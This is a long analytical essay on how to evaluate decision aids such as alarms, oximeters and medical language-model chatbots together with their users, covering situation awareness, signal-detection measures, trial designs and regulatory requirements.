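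Flach wanted researchers to keep studying the phenomenon. He hoped that describing it would lead them to discover how a system's design causes good or bad performance. On his view, "the tone helped because it improved awareness" is a starting point, and a researcher still has to find out which feature of the tone helped, such as that it continues between alarms or that nobody has to look at it.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, make a broader criticism, mainly of complacency, the idea that people become careless because they trust automation. They argue that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no result could prove these concepts wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They recommend focusing less on uncertain states of mind and more on the characteristics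 of performance. For a decision aid, these might include when operators check a reading, how long they take to respond and what they do after a wrong alert.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) answered these criticisms in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They cite a large body of experiments and argue that researchers can measure awareness through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and support these measures with computer models. They also argue that awareness is distinct from performance and that claims about it can be tested. The concept would be weakened if awareness scores did not help predict performance.

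SAGAT largely answers the charge of circularity, provided researchers use it. They can collect an operator's answers before an emergency and test whether those answers predict the response, which isn't possible when an investigator infers lost awareness from the accident itself. The complaint about relabelling is harder to dismiss. A high SAGAT score could reflect careful attention, good memory or long experience with the plant, and an aid might affect only one of these. A designer can't tell from the label "awareness" which one to support.

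### How well awareness scores predict performance

The defence relies on prediction, so it matters how strongly awareness scores are linked to performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and found a moderate positive association. Researchers often call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate, which would mean that differences in awareness scores account for about 9% of the variation in performance. That is enough to make the scores useful, but far too little for them to replace measures of performance.

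Earlier estimates may have been too high. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticise a 2019 meta-analysis by Endsley for selecting results by whether they were statistically significant. This kind of selection inflates the average. For example, if the true correlation is 0.2 and each study has 30 participants, a study needs a correlation above about 0.36 to be significant by the usual standard, and fewer than one in five would reach it. Averaging only those studies would give a figure well above 0.36, at least 1.8 times the true value.

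The selection also weakens the defence against Dekker and Hollnagel. If a researcher excludes an awareness measure as irrelevant because it did not predict performance, no result can show that awareness fails to predict performance. The concept can still be tested, but a fair test has to include the measures that did not predict performance.

Even a strong correlation between awareness and performance would not show that improving awareness with an aid improves performance. Experienced operators probably know more about the situation and also respond better to emergencies, so awareness and performance would be correlated even if awareness had no effect on performance. Randomly assigning people to different aids can rule out differences in experience, but the experiment still has to show that any improvement in performance came from awareness and not from another effect of the aid.

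### Findings that would count as a separate benefit

The clearest evidence that awareness is a separate benefit would come from comparing two aids with which operators reach the same combined d' and have the same d' of their own in the aided task. If one group could answer more questions about the rest of the situation and recovered faster when its aid failed, better detection of the aided signal could not explain the difference. The evidence would be even stronger if the operators who answered best before the failure also recovered fastest, and if differences in experience did not explain that link.

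Better answers alone would not be enough, because knowing more about a plant is a benefit only if it eventually changes something that matters, such as how soon operators act or how well they cope with a fault. Faster recovery without better answers would show a benefit beyond the aided decision, but it would give no reason to credit awareness, since the operators might just have been less tired.

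Existing studies provide parts of this case. Endsley and Kiris linked lower awareness to slower recovery, but participants also got different amounts of practice at making the decision under each level of automation, and that practice could affect recovery directly. Sanderson and Watson's breathing sound helped anaesthetists with a second task, a benefit that a detection score would not measure, but freeing their eyes explains this benefit at least as well as greater awareness does. In Jamieson and Skraaning's study of nuclear crews, higher awareness scores came with no measured advantage in handling plant faults.

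## What testing an aid on its own fails to predict

A hospital or an airline may know little about an aid before buying it except its standalone accuracy. A test without a user can't show whether the aid keeps anyone aware, and it doesn't reliably predict how much detection will improve. Early mammography software marked most cancers in its manufacturer's evaluation but brought no measurable benefit when American clinics adopted it. Designers who tune an alarm by itself also tend to miss the threshold that works best for the alarm and its operator together.

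### Why better operators get worse alarms

Operators can change how accurate an alarm seems without changing the alarm itself. The usual advice is to respond to a warning according to how often such warnings are right. In *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, Meyer and Bitan (2002) point out that when operators control a process, this frequency depends partly on them, because their actions affect how often faults occur.

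Suppose a plant runs for 1,000 periods, and a fault would develop in 100 of them if nobody intervened. An alarm detects 90% of faults and sounds in 10% of the periods without a fault. A skilled operator notices 80 of the faults as they develop and clears them before the alarm can detect them.

| | Faults remaining | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Silences that hide a fault |
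|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator clears none | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 of 820 |
| Operator clears 80 | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% | 2 of 884 |

The alarm's d' is about 2.56 in both rows, but the skilled operator hears five false alarms for every correct one. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the operator in the top row should report a fault after an alarm whenever their own evidence favours a fault even slightly, while the skilled operator should do so only if their own evidence is at least 5.4 times more likely with a fault than without one. Silence, however, is more reassuring for the skilled operator.

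Meyer and Bitan demonstrated the effect in a process control experiment. Because of this effect, a manager who compared two control rooms by their alarm logs might conclude that the better crew had the worse alarm system. That crew might also come to ignore the alarm, although it still detects most of the faults they miss.

If evaluators know how many faults the operators clear, they can easily correct for this. But the example assumes that the alarm detects the remaining 20 faults as easily as the other 80. A skilled operator probably clears the obvious faults, which are also the easiest for the alarm to detect. Suppose the alarm can detect 76 of the 80 obvious faults and 14 of the 20 others. Its hit rate would be 90% in an isolated test but 70% in use, and its d' would fall from 2.56 to about 1.81. Only one alarm in eight would be correct. So even d', which does not depend on the base rate,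 may differ between a test and a control room. Recorded data can't reveal this problem, because the faults stay in the recording even when an operator acts.

### What users fail to get from an aid

Users can also fail to reach the right answer even when the aid can produce it. Someone who asks a language model about their symptoms has to describe them, answer any questions and decide what to make of the reply. Many tests of medical models skip these steps by giving the model a complete account of the case.

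In a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, Bean and colleagues at Oxford compared language models tested alone with people using them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and that participants who used them did no better than a control group without AI.

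To get the right answer from a model, the user has to mention the facts that matter, the model has to identify the condition from what the user says, and the user has to accept the answer. To use invented figures, if each step succeeded 70% of the time, the user would end up with the right answer in only 34% of cases. Testing the models alone covered only the second step, with all the facts supplied.

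Those models date from 2024 or before. Hua and colleagues studied the opening of the conversation using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were available in July 2026. They wrote four cases that each begin with a vague message. In one, the patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning, but has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection. The cause could be diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, but the patient may not realise that the diabetes is relevant.

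Each model received each case once with no special instruction. In 9 of the 12 runs, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or regular medication in its first reply. Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to ask, before giving advice, the questions most likely to change the urgency. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies began with self-care advice, but still only one model asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication, where the decisive fact lay.

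The exception was a case that opened with "chest hurt", where all three models gave warning signs and asked questions even without the instruction. A test with only such alarming openings would have missed the problem. But early advice isn't always harmful, and without the instruction the models corrected dangerous plans in eight of the nine runs where a patient stated one. No real patients took part, so the runs show where information could be lost, but not how often this happens or whether anyone comes to harm.

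A trial in China had a more encouraging result. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports in *AI outperforms search engines in diagnosing respiratory diseases* that 2,400 adults without medical training answered questions about fictional patients between April and June 2025. They used either ordinary web search or LungDiag, a chatbot that adds specialist knowledge of respiratory disease to GPT-4o. The main analysis covered 2,176 questionnaires.

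| | With LungDiag | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overall | 70.0% | 55.4% |
| Correct answers about the diagnosis | 81.2% | 54.5% |
| Correct answers about the level of care needed | 53.4% | 47.1% |
| Hit rate for high-priority cases | 85.6% | 80.9% |
| False-alarm rate for high-priority cases | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Median time taken | 527 seconds | 461 seconds |

For high-priority cases, these rates correspond to a d' of about 1.4 with LungDiag and 1.0 with web search, so participants using LungDiag were better at distinguishing urgent cases, not just readier to call a case urgent. The specialist knowledge, the narrower range of diseases or the different comparison group might explain why the result was better than in the Oxford study. A newer general model can't, since GPT-4o was also one of the models in that study. The gain was about 27 percentage points for diagnosis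 and only six for the level of care. A patient at home mainly has to decide whether to seek help and how soon, and a test of diagnosis would greatly overstate how much the chatbot helps with that.

Medical training may make it easier to benefit from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those using a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. Medical students know which findings to report and can judge whether a suggested disease fits those findings. However, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much of the gain depended on the students' training.

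Training does not remove the opposite risk, that users accept a wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had 46 physicians who assess skin conditions make 736 pairs of decisions. The model made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when it was wrong. The physicians did not know that some of its answers and citations were incorrect. The model correctly answered 86.4% of the questions the researchers sampled from, but that figure can't show how many of its errors a physician would catch.

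Testing aids on their own can also exaggerate how much more a better aid will help. *Leaving money on the table* found that people used better aids less efficiently, so a buyer who pays more for a better aid may gain less accuracy than the test results suggest.

### Better detection without better outcomes

An aid may help users detect more problems without making anyone better off. Finding a problem earlier helps a patient only if someone can respond, the response works and the problem would not have gone away by itself. Pulse oximetry is a good test of whether these conditions hold because it clearly improves detection and researchers have studied it in large trials.

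Møller and colleagues (1993) ran the largest trial, which randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to monitoring with or without an oximeter. *Pulse Oximetry* reports that myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, was less common with the oximeter. The two groups had similar numbers of post-operative complications and hospital deaths.

A later systematic review of randomised trials reached much the same conclusion about deaths. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* reports that, in this review, oximetry reduced hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen, by 33 to 67% but had no statistically significant effect on mortality. The reduction in hypoxaemia suggests that staff acted on the oximeter's readings. If oximetry did not improve survival, the most likely reasons are that the episodes staff prevented were rarely dangerous or that staff without an oximeter usually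 noticed the dangerous ones in time.

But the trials can't establish that oximetry saves no lives. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* states that deaths around the time of surgery are so rare that none of the trials was large enough to detect an effect on them. If oximetry prevented half of a kind of death that occurs once in 10,000 operations, a trial the size of Møller's, with about 10,400 patients per group, would have on average about one such death without oximeters and half a death with them. A trial would need about 470,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

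A trial of 20,802 patients could miss a benefit even if it counted deaths from all causes. If 1% of patients died in hospital, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if oximetry prevented about a third of all deaths, including those unrelated to oxygen. Rarity is a less convincing explanation for the similar numbers of complications, because complications are much more common than deaths.

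Trials after surgery show the same pattern. *Pulse Oximetry* describes one by Ochroch and colleagues with 1,219 patients on a surgical ward. Of those with continuous oximetry, 6.7% later moved to intensive care, compared with 8.5% of those checked intermittently. This difference could easily be due to chance. Transfers specifically for lung complications, where one would expect a benefit, were less common with continuous monitoring. *Defining, Evaluating, and Managing Postoperative Respiratory Depression*, a survey that sought agreement among experts, concludes that continuous monitoring detects low oxygen earlier, but reports no significant difference in transfers to intensive care, length of stay or the need to put patients back on a breathing tube.

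Outcomes may improve more when better detection comes with a better response. *The impact of pulse oximetry on diagnosis, management and outcomes* reviews studies by Duke and colleagues of children with pneumonia in Papua New Guinea. The first, at a highland hospital, compared oximeters with clinical signs for deciding which children needed oxygen. Deaths within 30 days fell by 35%, but the drop was not statistically significant. In a larger study of five hospitals, oximeters were part of an improved oxygen system, and deaths in hospital fell by more than a third overall, though in only two of the five. A study of 36 hospitals also introduced a continuous electricity supply and measures to improve care, and deaths from pneumonia fell by 59%.

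These studies compared death rates before and after the changes and had no control hospitals, so other improvements during the same years could have contributed. They also can't separate the effect of the oximeters from that of the rest of the system. Still, an oximeter plausibly saves more lives where staff would otherwise not know which child needs oxygen and now have oxygen to give. In an operating theatre, an anaesthetist is already watching the patient and controlling the oxygen supply. The same oximeter, with the same accuracy, could therefore prevent many deaths in one place and hardly any in another.

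### Aids that compete for attention

Testing an aid on its own doesn't account for the operator's limited time to respond to it, or for other aids they may already be responding to. For example, a control room might have 12 alarms, each for a different fault and each with a 5% chance of sounding falsely in any hour. That rate might look acceptable when one alarm is tested alone, but with all 12 in use, the chance of at least one false alarm in an hour without faults is 46%.

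Suppose each kind of fault occurs in one hour out of 200 and the alarms detect 90% of them. Over 1,000 hours, the 12 alarms would produce 54 correct alerts and about 597 false ones. At five minutes per alert, the operators would spend about 54 hours checking them. A thirteenth alarm of the same quality would detect 4.5 faults, add about 50 false alerts and require another four and a half hours of checking. If the operators would have noticed three of those 4.5 faults anyway, the alarm would help them catch 1.5 extra faults, at about three hours of checking for each.

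Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else they could have done with those hours:

$$\text{net benefit} = qV - n\,t\,w$$

Here *q* is the number of extra faults caught, *V* is the value of catching one, *n* is the number of alerts, *t* is the time needed to check one and *w* is the value of a minute of the operator's attention elsewhere. A test of the alarm alone can help predict *n*, but not *q*, which depends on what the operators would have noticed without the alarm, or *t* and *w*, which depend on the rest of their work.

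Operators' time is also more valuable at some points in a shift than at others, and alarms often sound together when operators have the least time. An average over 1,000 hours understates how much the alarms compete for operators' time then. An alarm that is worth having by itself can therefore make a control room worse, even if it is as accurate as every alarm already there.

Advice also takes attention, so an operator who considers a recommendation and then rejects it has less time left to solve the problem unaided. Studying the reasons for the recommendation might still help the operator solve it, but a designer would need evidence of that before counting it as a benefit. In the Chinese trial, participants took about a minute longer with the chatbot than with web search. The extra minute matters little to someone at home, but it could matter to a doctor with a queue of patients.

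### The case for isolated tests

Isolated tests are still useful, partly because they can cover far more cases than a study with people. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, giving each case to each model ten times, for a total of 9,900 assessments. The repetition measured how much a model's advice varied on the same case. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not more accurate overall. A developer can rerun such a test whenever a model changes, whereas a trial with patients may take longer than the model stays in use.

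Testing an aid on its own also lets researchers change one detail at a time. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a health service, launched by OpenAI in January 2026, on 60 cases in 16 versions each, 960 in all. The service recommended too low a level of care for 52% of the emergencies, for example by advising someone with diabetic ketoacidosis to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) when the account included friends or relatives who played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. Repeating this comparison with 20 users for each of the 960 versions would take 19,200 sessions.

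A poor result in such a test deserves more weight than a good one, because users who follow bad advice are at risk, whereas good advice may never reach them. But the test has to be sound. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that a test's format can partly cause apparent failures in consumer health AI. The researchers published their prompts and the models' raw outputs, so others can check the claim without recruiting participants.

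Developers also need isolated tests to find out why an aid fails in use. If Bean and colleagues had tested only people using the models, developers might have concluded that the models lacked medical knowledge. But when tested alone, the models could name the condition from a full account, so the problem more likely lay in how people and models exchanged information. Hua and colleagues could then look for a fault in the opening exchange by keeping the patient's messages the same and changing only the instruction.

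The study of physicians depended in a different way on testing the model on its own. Its researchers had to know which of the model's answers were wrong before any physician saw them, so that they could tell sensible reliance on the model from false reliance.

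## How to test for benefits and harms beyond detection

A hospital that tests an aid together with its users still has to decide what to measure. As a starting point, Meyer and Kuchar propose that an aid should either improve detection or provide another clearly specified benefit. If nobody can demonstrate either, the organisation should think carefully before installing it. Meyer and Kuchar want every evaluation to include a detection analysis, but not to treat it as the final criterion.

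The claim that a decision aid "keeps operators aware" is too vague to test. It has to state what operators will know that they otherwise would not, how a tester could check that they know it, and what they will do better as a result. For example, a test could disprove the claim that anaesthetists using a new oximeter tone will know more about the patient's blood pressure, because they spend less time looking at the saturation figure, and will therefore treat a fall in blood pressure sooner.

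The rule sets only a minimum, because an aid that improves detection passes even if it leaves operators knowing less about everything else. Testers should also specify possible harms in advance.

Watching people use an aid is a good way to find out which benefits to specify. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used AI interfaces that combined up to eight kinds of information, such as unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done. Besides persuading them to accept or reject a recommendation, this information sometimes led them to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions. Such a study can suggest a benefit, but a controlled comparison is needed to show that decisions improve.

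### Four conditions

Suppose an aid warns control-room operators of one kind of fault. A tester can run the same simulated cases under four conditions: the operator alone, the aid alone, the operator with content-free alerts, and the operator with the real aid.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Aid alone and operator alone | How much the aid could add, using Meyer and Kuchar's formula |
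| Content-free alerts and operator alone | The effect of prompting the operator |
| Real aid and content-free alerts | The effect of the aid's information, including any change in attention it causes |
| Real aid and aid alone | Whether the operator improves on the aid |

Leaving out a condition can make a result impossible to interpret. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people worked on visual puzzles, either alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles. People working alone solved 24.6%, and the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The AI's answers clearly helped, but people did no better with them than the AI did alone.

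A second comparison tested 80 people on questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time, and people who saw only its answers scored 48.5%. There was no unaided group, so it is unclear whether the answers helped or hindered them. People who also read the AI's explanations scored 72.5%, which is better than the AI alone, so they must have corrected some of its errors.

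Random advice is a poor control for the real aid because people follow it, as Meyer's students followed worthless warnings. Suppose an operator is right 77% of the time alone and copies random yes-or-no advice in one case out of five. In a balanced task, accuracy falls to about 72%. An aid that had no effect would then look about five percentage points better than the control.

A content-free alert avoids this problem if operators understand that it recommends nothing. The tester should tell them this and play the tones as often as the real alerts but at times unrelated to the faults, for example by copying the timing of alerts from another participant's session with different cases. If operators still report more faults just after a tone, both when there is a fault and when there isn't, they are treating it as advice. The tester should also ask operators how much help they expect, because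 the groups may differ and the sham-AI experiments suggest that this might slightly affect performance.

### Measures beyond detection

To test whether a decision aid saves operators effort, the tester can give them a second task, such as logging routine readings while they watch for faults. The tester has to tell every group how important each task is, or one group may neglect the log to find more faults.

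The tester should write the awareness questions before seeing any results and ask them during pauses, as in SAGAT. Most should concern parts of the plant the aid doesn't report on, with a few about what it does report as a check. If operators improve only on those few, the aid has just passed on its own information.

Workload ratings are more informative alongside awareness scores, which show whether an aid that saves effort also leaves operators less informed. Confidence ratings are a poor substitute for either measure. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer, after seeing it, and after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left confidence almost unchanged. Seeing the explanation raised confidence but not accuracy.

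The test also needs cases in which the aid fails. In some, the aid should unexpectedly miss a fault or give a false alert. In others, the tester should switch the aid off and tell the operators it is off. The unaided group has to judge the same cases for comparison.

The aid's failures have to be rare in a test, or operators will learn to distrust it. Each operator therefore sees few failures, so the test needs many operators. If 60 operators per group each face two faults that the aid misses, the tester has about a 90% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 50% in the share of those faults that operators find, but less than a 40% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 60%. These estimates are optimistic because they treat each operator's two answers as unrelated.

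### Reading a set of results

All figures in this table are invented. Three groups of operators looked for a fault present in half the cases. The aid had a d' of 1.0 when scored alone and was not biased toward yes or no. After several weeks, every group worked a final session without alerts.

| Measure | Operator alone | Content-free alerts | Real aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| d' for the fault | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.67 |
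| Hit rate in cases where the aid gives no alert | 77% | 79% | 47% |
| False-alarm rate in those cases | 23% | 21% | 10% |
| Routine readings logged on time | 80% | 79% | 90% |
| Correct answers about the rest of the plant | 70% | 74% | 61% |
| Workload rating, from 0 to 100 | 60 | 61 | 47 |
| d' in the final session without alerts | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.30 |

If operators' attention is unchanged, the best possible combined d' is about 1.71. They reached 1.67, so a tester who read only the first row would conclude that they were using the aid almost perfectly.

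The next two rows contradict that. The hit rate should drop somewhat when the aid is silent, but an operator with a d' of 1.5 who gave silence exactly the right weight would still find about 58% of the faults the aid missed, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. These operators found only 47% at the same false-alarm rate. Their own d' in those cases was about 1.2, which suggests that they looked less carefully when the aid was silent. They must have looked more carefully after alerts, when their d' was about 1.7, and this hid the loss in the overall score.

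The log and the workload ratings support a claim that the aid saves effort. Although the operators logged more readings, their answers about the rest of the plant showed that they knew less about what it was doing, which counts against a claim that the aid keeps them aware.

The meaningless tones improved d' by more than half as much as the aid did, so a cheap timer might be a serious alternative to the aid. Operators also answered questions about the plant slightly better with the tones, although in a real experiment a difference of four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

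This aid meets Meyer and Kuchar's rule for both detection and saved effort. Whether to install it depends on how often it will be unavailable and how serious a fault elsewhere in the plant would be. The designers could also test a version that occasionally sounds a meaningless tone during long silences.

### How repeated use complicates the comparison

Operators change as they use an aid, so the same comparison can give different results in the first week and the tenth. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four estimands, or effects that a trial might aim to estimate. The results below, again invented, give the share of correct decisions in week ten.

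| Effect | Operators compared in week ten | Result, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Using the aid for the first time (88%), never used it (80%) | +8 |
| Habituation | Used it all along (83%), using it for the first time (88%) | −5 |
| Global | Used it all along (83%), never used it (80%) | +3 |
| Skilling | Used it until now and just lost it (76%), never used it (80%) | −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. Most trials are designed to measure the global effect, which would be a small benefit here. They would not show that the aid helped much more at first, or that operators who lost it did worse than if they had never had it.

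A change in the global effect doesn't have to come from habituation. If τ is the global effect, δ the immediate effect and Δ the habituation effect, then the change between the first occasion and occasion *t* is

$$\tau_t - \tau_1 = (\delta_t - \delta_1) + \Delta_t$$

The term in brackets covers changes that would have happened without earlier use of the aid, such as cases getting harder or operators gaining experience. To separate the two parts, the trial must include some operators who first receive the aid late.

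Measuring the four effects does not show what causes them. Habituation could be harmful because operators accept everything the aid indicates or because they have begun to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. A negative skilling effect would be stronger evidence than the colonoscopy study, which had no comparison centres, but it still could not show whether operators had lost an ability or just a habit of searching.

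Wang and Baiocchi also assume that an aid affects a patient only through the decision about that patient. This excludes any benefit to other patients or tasks when the aid frees attention for them. A tester studying awareness should therefore estimate the four effects separately for the second task and the awareness questions.

### Crossover or parallel groups

In a crossover trial, each operator works both with and without the aid, half of them in each order. In a parallel trial, each operator works in only one condition. A crossover trial removes differences in skill between groups, so it needs fewer people. If operators' scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.6, 40 operators in a crossover trial give about the same precision as 200 in a parallel one.

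A crossover trial makes this saving only if the aid's effects end when operators stop using it. An operator who has spent a week with the aid may search less carefully in the following week without it, which lowers the baseline. Reversing the order for half of the operators balances out the effect of ordinary practice, but not a habit that only the aid produces. Crossover trials therefore suit short tests of detection, while tests of awareness, habituation and skill need parallel groups. If carry-over appears in a crossover trial, the tester can still analyse the first period alone, as a small parallel trial.

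Some researchers instead decide at random, case by case, whether the operator gets the aid, which mixes the conditions even more closely. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time. At first it makes operators 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it, and long use adds another 20. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, giving the aid in every case would eventually raise accuracy by 18 points. A long trial that gave it in a random half of the cases would measure a gain of 12 points, because operators would have had half as much exposure. If operators instead learned to ignore the aid after seeing its errors, such a trial would overestimate the benefit.

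Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some operators always have the aid, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. This makes all four effects measurable but leaves few operators for each comparison. With 100 operators and five occasions, their formula assigns about 15 to never having the aid, 12 to always having it, 42 to starting later and 30 to stopping. On the last occasion, estimating the skilling effect would mean comparing about nine operators with 15.

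For estimating the global effect alone, the simpler case-by-case trial is often more accurate than the double wedge, despite its bias. In simulations of operators who increasingly agreed with an aid, the double wedge had a smaller overall error only with more than about 175 operators when carry-over was strong, or about 3,700 when it was weak. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 operators.

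That review covered 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the aid was removed. Of the 189 that randomly assigned individual operators to conditions, 124 used parallel groups and 65 used a crossover design. An AI tool did the searching and screening and one person checked the results, so the counts are approximate, but a few errors could not explain why so few trials examined repeated use.

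### What regulators require

A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers one class of software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. It requires manufacturers to show that the software improves readers' performance when they use it as instructed. Manufacturers can use standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study, "as applicable". The eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, contains the same requirement for some diagnostic software.

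This resembles the detection half of Meyer and Kuchar's rule. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) adds that manufacturers have to base the evidence on measures of diagnostic accuracy, so showing only that the software saves effort isn't enough. Most of the document is non-binding advice on reader studies. A companion document, FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), covers standalone testing.

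The usual control is a reader without the software. For software that acts as a second reader, the FDA also suggests comparing it with two clinicians. It describes two main designs:

- **Sequential:** the reader interprets each image alone and then immediately sees the marks. This suits second-reader software, but the marks arrive with extra reading time, which could account for some of the benefit. Readers who know that marks are coming may also report less on their own.
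- **Crossover:** the reader sees each image with and without the software, in sessions at least four weeks apart. This suits software that shows its marks from the start.

The sequential design can't show whether marks narrow the search, because readers have finished their own search before any marks appear. The FDA suggests discouraging under-reporting by leaving some cases unaided and revealing which ones only after the first reading. The four-week gap in the crossover design is meant to let readers forget the images, and the FDA doesn't claim it undoes habits formed while using the software.

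This advice also makes it awkward to test how readers cope when the software fails. The FDA allows manufacturers to add difficult cases, but recommends against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. Alberdi and colleagues chose cases this way when they selected cancers that the software had missed. Both approaches are reasonable. Including too many failures would distort an estimate of average performance, but a study needs enough of them to show how readers cope. A manufacturer could analyse a separate set of failures for this purpose.

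Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that in April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt four types of radiology software from review before sale. The petition had argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. It also said that over several years it had put every application for one type of software on hold, partly because of deficiencies in performance testing or results.

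That reply gives a good reason to test how readers perform when the software is wrong. But all the endpoints listed in the FDA's advice on reader studies measure accuracy, so a manufacturer could follow the advice without measuring workload, performance on other tasks or what happens when the software is withdrawn.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. These requirements are closer to the awareness view than the FDA's accuracy measures are, but the article sets no score for judging whether an overseer is aware enough. Awareness questions and failure trials could provide evidence of that awareness.

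### When a detection test is enough

Some evaluations need only a calculation. If operators have a d' of 1.5 and an aid has a d' of 0.5, their combined d' can't exceed 1.58 even if the aid passes on all of its evidence. If nobody has specified another benefit, the organisation can reject the aid without recruiting participants.

A short comparison of operators with and without the aid is usually enough when all of these conditions hold:

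- The only benefit anyone claims is better detection.
- The operator has no other urgent task during the decision.
- The cases are separate, so that understanding one does not depend on having followed the others.
- Operators rarely have to work without the aid, or a mistake when they do is cheap to correct.

Software that checks finished paperwork for missing entries might meet all of these conditions. An alarm in an operating theatre meets almost none of them, because the anaesthetist has other tasks, follows one patient continuously and has to cope if the alarm fails.

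A fuller test is worth paying for only if its results could change the organisation's decision about installing the aid. The hypothetical experiment, with 60 operators in each of three groups for one day, would take 180 days of operators' time, and studying the effects of months of use would take more. If the experiment cost £200,000 and had a one-in-ten chance of preventing a £5 million mistake, it would save £500,000 on average before subtracting its cost.

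An organisation can also collect some evidence while it installs the aid. A hospital group that needs a year to equip 20 sites can randomise the order and compare sites that have the aid with sites still waiting. Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning whole sites when colleagues may influence each other's use of an aid. The group can also test how well staff manage without the aid by switching it off for occasional announced sessions, where this is safe. Twenty sites are too few to detect small effects, but the group could detect a large loss of skill before all its sites depended on the aid.
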